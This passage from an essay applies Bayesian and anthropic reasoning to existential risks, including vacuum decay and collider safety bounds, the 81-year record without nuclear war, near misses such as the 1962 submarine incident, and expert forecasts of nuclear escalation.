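One hypothetical disaster, *vacuum decay*, can't be tested this way. Empty space would collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or study a place where it had already happened. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth, which formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to put an upper limit on the risk. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier than Earth. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time before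 it strikes a given region is more than 2.5 billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that this argument does not work for planetary risks in general. A planet that forms late is as likely to last another 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so if disasters only destroy existing planets, the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence of how often they happen. The argument works only for disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming, which vacuum decay would do but an asteroid or a supernova would not. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in their extended paper for spotting loopholes in its first version, and they rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

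Thomas makes the same objection here as he does to the work on human extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that observers had evolved before any vacuum decay, and asked only whether the Earth's late formation was surprising given that. They left out the evidence from 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay in our region. If τ is the average time before vacuum decay, in billions of years, the chance of going that long without it is e^(−13.7/τ). This chance is 5% when τ is about 4.5, so the lower limit on τ rises from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion. For a disaster that could happen only after the Earth had formed, the relevant period is 4.6 billion years, which gives a lower limit of about 1.5 billion.

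These figures are relevant to whether physicists should run certain experiments, which a few people decide on behalf of everyone else. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a safety report on a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which found that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. They combine this with a natural rate of at most one disaster in a billion years to put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion a year.

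Thomas's correction would roughly halve that limit. An objection from Kent would make it a hundred times higher. Kent noted that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report shows only that natural disasters would be ten times as frequent as those from accelerators. Those assumptions may well be false, but nobody had shown that their probability was small compared with one in a trillion. With about eight billion people alive, an annual risk of one in a trillion amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year, and a risk a hundred times higher amounts to 0.8. Even the lower figure did not reassure Kent, because the disaster would also prevent all future generations from living.

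Kent's objection matters more to the decision than Thomas's. The universe's survival is evidence about an experiment only if nature has already done something similar, however old the universe is, and physicists have to judge how similar it was.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People who credit this to *deterrence*, the policy of preventing attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation, often see the record as a reason to keep the policy. To see how far the record supports them, suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war under deterrence is constant and equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 3%.

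| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Prior | Chance of 81 years without one | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| 3% | 33.3% | 8.5% | 5.8% |

The average risk falls from 1.37% a year to about 0.54%. This is a large update, but it still leaves a 27% chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years.

Suppose a government can replace deterrence with another policy, and cares only about the risk of war in the coming year. If the alternative carries a risk of 1%, the government should have switched before there was any record, but should now keep deterrence. If the alternative's risk is 0.3%, it should switch with or without the record, and if the risk is 2%, it should keep deterrence in both cases. The 81-year record changes the best policy only if the alternative's risk lies between 0.54% and 1.37%.

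A government that had to choose one policy for the next 81 years should compare the total risks over that time. The record would then change the best policy only if the alternative's yearly risk were between about 0.39% and 0.89%. This range is lower than the one for a shorter commitment because, if several decades pass without war, deterrence is probably one of the safer kinds.

The harder problem is estimating the risk of the alternative. Surviving eighty-one years under deterrence is little direct evidence about the risk in a world that had given up nuclear weapons, where a country might secretly rebuild them. It is better evidence about a smaller reform, such as making a government's missiles slower to launch. Suppose this would halve the risk, whatever it is. Using the estimate from before the update, the reform would reduce the annual risk by 0.68 percentage points, compared with 0.27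 using the updated estimate. If the reform had no drawbacks, the government should adopt it on either estimate, but if it had some, the update might make it no longer worthwhile.

Most people have no say in decisions about nuclear weapons. *The nuclear gamble*, published by the European Union's research service, CORDIS, describes a project led by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas. He notes that these decisions commit whole populations for decades and could wipe them out in minutes. His project found that nuclear policies also make it harder for citizens to hold their governments to account. Leaders are in the position of the officer who sends a soldier on patrol, and they may know about narrow escapes that the public has never heard of.

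### Deterrence or luck

The Spectator's *How nukes made the world safer* (2026) counts 20 nuclear crises between 1945 and 2001, none of which became an all-out war, and takes this as proof that deterrence works. The think tank Defense Priorities says deterrence might work because a nuclear war would be so terrible that leaders are unlikely to start one, and because a taboo against using the weapons restrains them further.

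Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of past accidents often suggest that deterrence "fails safe," because calmer people prevail and technical safeguards work. The world may instead have been lucky. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) warns that people are overconfident about their ability to control nuclear crises. Pelopidas's later project examined incidents in which events beyond anyone's control, such as technical failures and breaches of protocol, averted disaster. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* likewise concluded that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying their instructions.

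Surviving the 20 crises is evidence about how dangerous a typical crisis was. If each had a 1 in 3 chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about 1 in 3,300. That chance rises to 12% if the risk per crisis was 10%, 54% if it was 3%, and 82% if it was 1%. So a typical crisis was almost certainly less dangerous than Kennedy thought 1962 was, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the risk was 1% or 3%.

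It is also hard to tell from the count why the crises ended peacefully. Leaders may have feared nuclear retaliation, respected the taboo, remembered the Second World War, or had too little to gain from fighting. Survival is likely under each of these explanations, so it isn't evidence for deterrence over the others. The Spectator's writer argues for deterrence by claiming that such crises would "surely" have led to war before 1945. The argument depends on that claim, which needs support from the history of earlier crises.

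People who credit luck may mean that the yearly risk was high. The record counts against that claim, since in the table above, 81 years without a war favour a risk of 0.1% over one of 3% by about 11 to 1. They may instead mean that unplanned events prevented a war on some occasions. Survival is not evidence against this second claim, which may be true even if the average risk was fairly low. If deterrence had a 97% chance of getting the world through each crisis, it would be very reliable in any one of them, but the world would still have needed some luck to get through 20.

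Avoiding a war in the past is a reason for confidence about the future only if the things that prevented it will be there next time. A safety switch that stopped a bomb from exploding is such a reason if engineers have since fitted the same switch to every bomb, but a particular officer happening to be on board a particular submarine is not.

### How close the close calls were

The engineer Martin Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss where heads means nuclear war. He argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a row of tails leaves out useful information, because on some tosses the coin teetered on its edge before it fell.

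The world came close to nuclear war on 27 October 1962, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain thought that a world war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him down. On the same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to bring it home carried nuclear missiles, and only the pilots' discipline prevented their use.

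Other incidents were accidents. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes one in 1980, when a worker at an American missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw out its nine-megaton warhead, which landed about 100 feet from the entry gate without detonating.

*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) disputes the usual lesson from such stories. Tertrais examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant." According to Chatham House (2022), experts still disagree about what counts as a near miss. Governments also keep some cases secret, so the political scientist Bennett treats the number of publicly known cases as a minimum.

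The number of close calls may matter less than one would expect. In the village below the volcano, each near miss suggested that eruptions were more frequent but less deadly. We can apply the same model and uniform priors to 81 years of deterrence, assuming at most one close call a year. The expected yearly risk is 0.60% with no close calls and 0.80% with one, and it only about doubles, to 1.18%, with all 49 of the cases Tertrais examined.

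Judgements about how close a single crisis came to nuclear war can make a much bigger difference. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange in 1962 at 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled thinking there was no real risk. Hellman counts one crisis of that size in the 66 years from 1955 to 2021. If such crises happen at that rate and each is as dangerous as Bundy thought, they add about 0.015% a year to the risk of nuclear war. If Kennedy's odds are right, and the war he feared would have been nuclear, they add between 0.5% and 0.76% a year.

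Hellman puts the yearly risk at about 1%. He argues that 10% is too high, since the world would probably not have survived this long at that rate, and that 0.1% is too low. At 0.1%, deterrence could go on for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became a serious likelihood. Hellman expects about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war.

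The argument against 10% a year is strong, because a risk that high would have left only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 66 years. The argument against 0.1% depends on whose estimate of the risk from each crisis we accept. If each of 15 crises has a 1 in 3 chance of leading to nuclear war, at least one almost certainly will, but if each has a 1 in 100 chance, the total risk is only 14%. Hellman replies that estimates made at the time need revising, because American leaders did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet forces could have used against an invasion of Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it doesn't give us a way to calculate a better one.

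### Recent estimates

Other recent estimates are lower than Hellman's. Williams, Karger and colleagues (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, the experts' median answer was 5%, which comes to about 0.24% a year. Katzenstein (*The Missiles of 1962*, 2025) cites the statistician Nate Silver's assumption of about 0.35% a year for a large nuclear war and calls it not unreasonable. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in the next 200 years is about 50%.

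These figures normally reflect the world's survival already, as the historian's view of the Cold War does, so lowering them again because the world survived would count the same evidence twice.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon over the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Kwong and colleagues also found extraordinary uncertainty when they asked 36 experts how likely various imagined crises were to escalate. Forecasters usually improve by comparing many predictions with what happened, but there have been too few nuclear crises for that.

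Leaders act on such estimates anyway. Kwong and colleagues quote the former American secretary of state Antony Blinken, who said that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons would be extremely serious. Fear of such a rise was part of the reason the United States was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons. Blinken needed to know how much sending them would raise the risk in that crisis, and a yearly average over eight decades gives only rough evidence about that.

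### A war that leaves survivors

Taylor rejected the anthropic shadow even for a cold war that could kill everyone. A real nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, and they would know it had happened.

This makes the selection effect much weaker. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a nuclear war in our past, and that such a war would have killed one billion of eight billion people. We can apply the formula that Ćirković and his co-authors used for eruptions, replacing the chance that humanity survives with the share of people who survive. About 47% of people should then find a war in their past, so the supposed correction is a factor of 1.07, compared with 5.5 for the eruption. Even someone who rejects all of Thomas's arguments has little reason to ignore the record.

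Your existence doesn't explain why there was no nuclear war in the 1960s, even though you in particular would probably never have been born if there had been one, since your parents might never have met. The LessWrong post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* shows that the same reasoning would explain everything else you know. For example, King George VI had five siblings. If he had had six, nobody with exactly your present knowledge would exist, because you now know that he had five. Your existence would then also explain the size of the king's family.

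One commenter answered that a war changes the number of observers far more than another royal baby does. That is a fair distinction, but it makes the size of the effect depend on how many people the war would kill. A second commenter imagined Martian historians who, like Jill, could not explain the Earth's escape by pointing to their own existence.

### When the danger has changed

All these calculations assume that the risk has stayed the same, which is doubtful for nuclear war. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and the world now has about 12,000. But The Spectator reports that the number is rising again, and that China has gone from 250 warheads in 2013 to more than 600. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for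 Strategic Stability* points out that many of the newer nuclear powers have authoritarian leaders with few institutions to restrain them, so the leaders' personal biases have more effect on what they do.

Survival is evidence about the risk in the past, which may differ from the risk now. In the example with three possible risks, suppose there is a 30% chance that conditions have changed so much that the old record no longer applies. The average risk is then 0.7 × 0.54% + 0.3 × 1.37%, or about 0.79%. If the record certainly no longer applied, the average would return to 1.37%, however long the peace had lasted.

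Artificial intelligence could cause this kind of change. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports on a Vatican meeting where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons is rapidly eroding human control over the decision to use them. Several close calls ended well because a person hesitated or disobeyed. If machines take over the work of people in those positions, or leave them less time to think, the past 81 years will be weaker evidence about the next 81. AI might also prevent some human errors, so the change alone does not show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

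There may be no relevant record of surviving an entirely new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology from theirs. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural diseases for 200,000 years, but for most of that time it faced no engineered ones. The recent review *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more destructive weapons possible.

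A short survival record doesn't tell us much about risk either. Suppose a new technology has existed for three years, and its yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 3%. Three years without a catastrophe lower the average risk only from 1.37% to 1.32%. If its makers are increasing its power each year, even that small update may not apply to next year's version.

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, but how strongly this suggests that it will survive the next one depends on which past inventions are comparable. With the uniform prior from the volcano example, surviving n dangerous technologies leaves a chance of 1 in n + 2 that the next will be fatal. That chance is 20% if only three past inventions were comparable and about 0.1% if a thousand were. Most inventions, such as bicycles and refrigerators, could never have killed everyone, so surviving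 them is not evidence that we would survive engineered diseases. Anyone who relies on the longer list first has to show that the new technology is comparable to the inventions on it.
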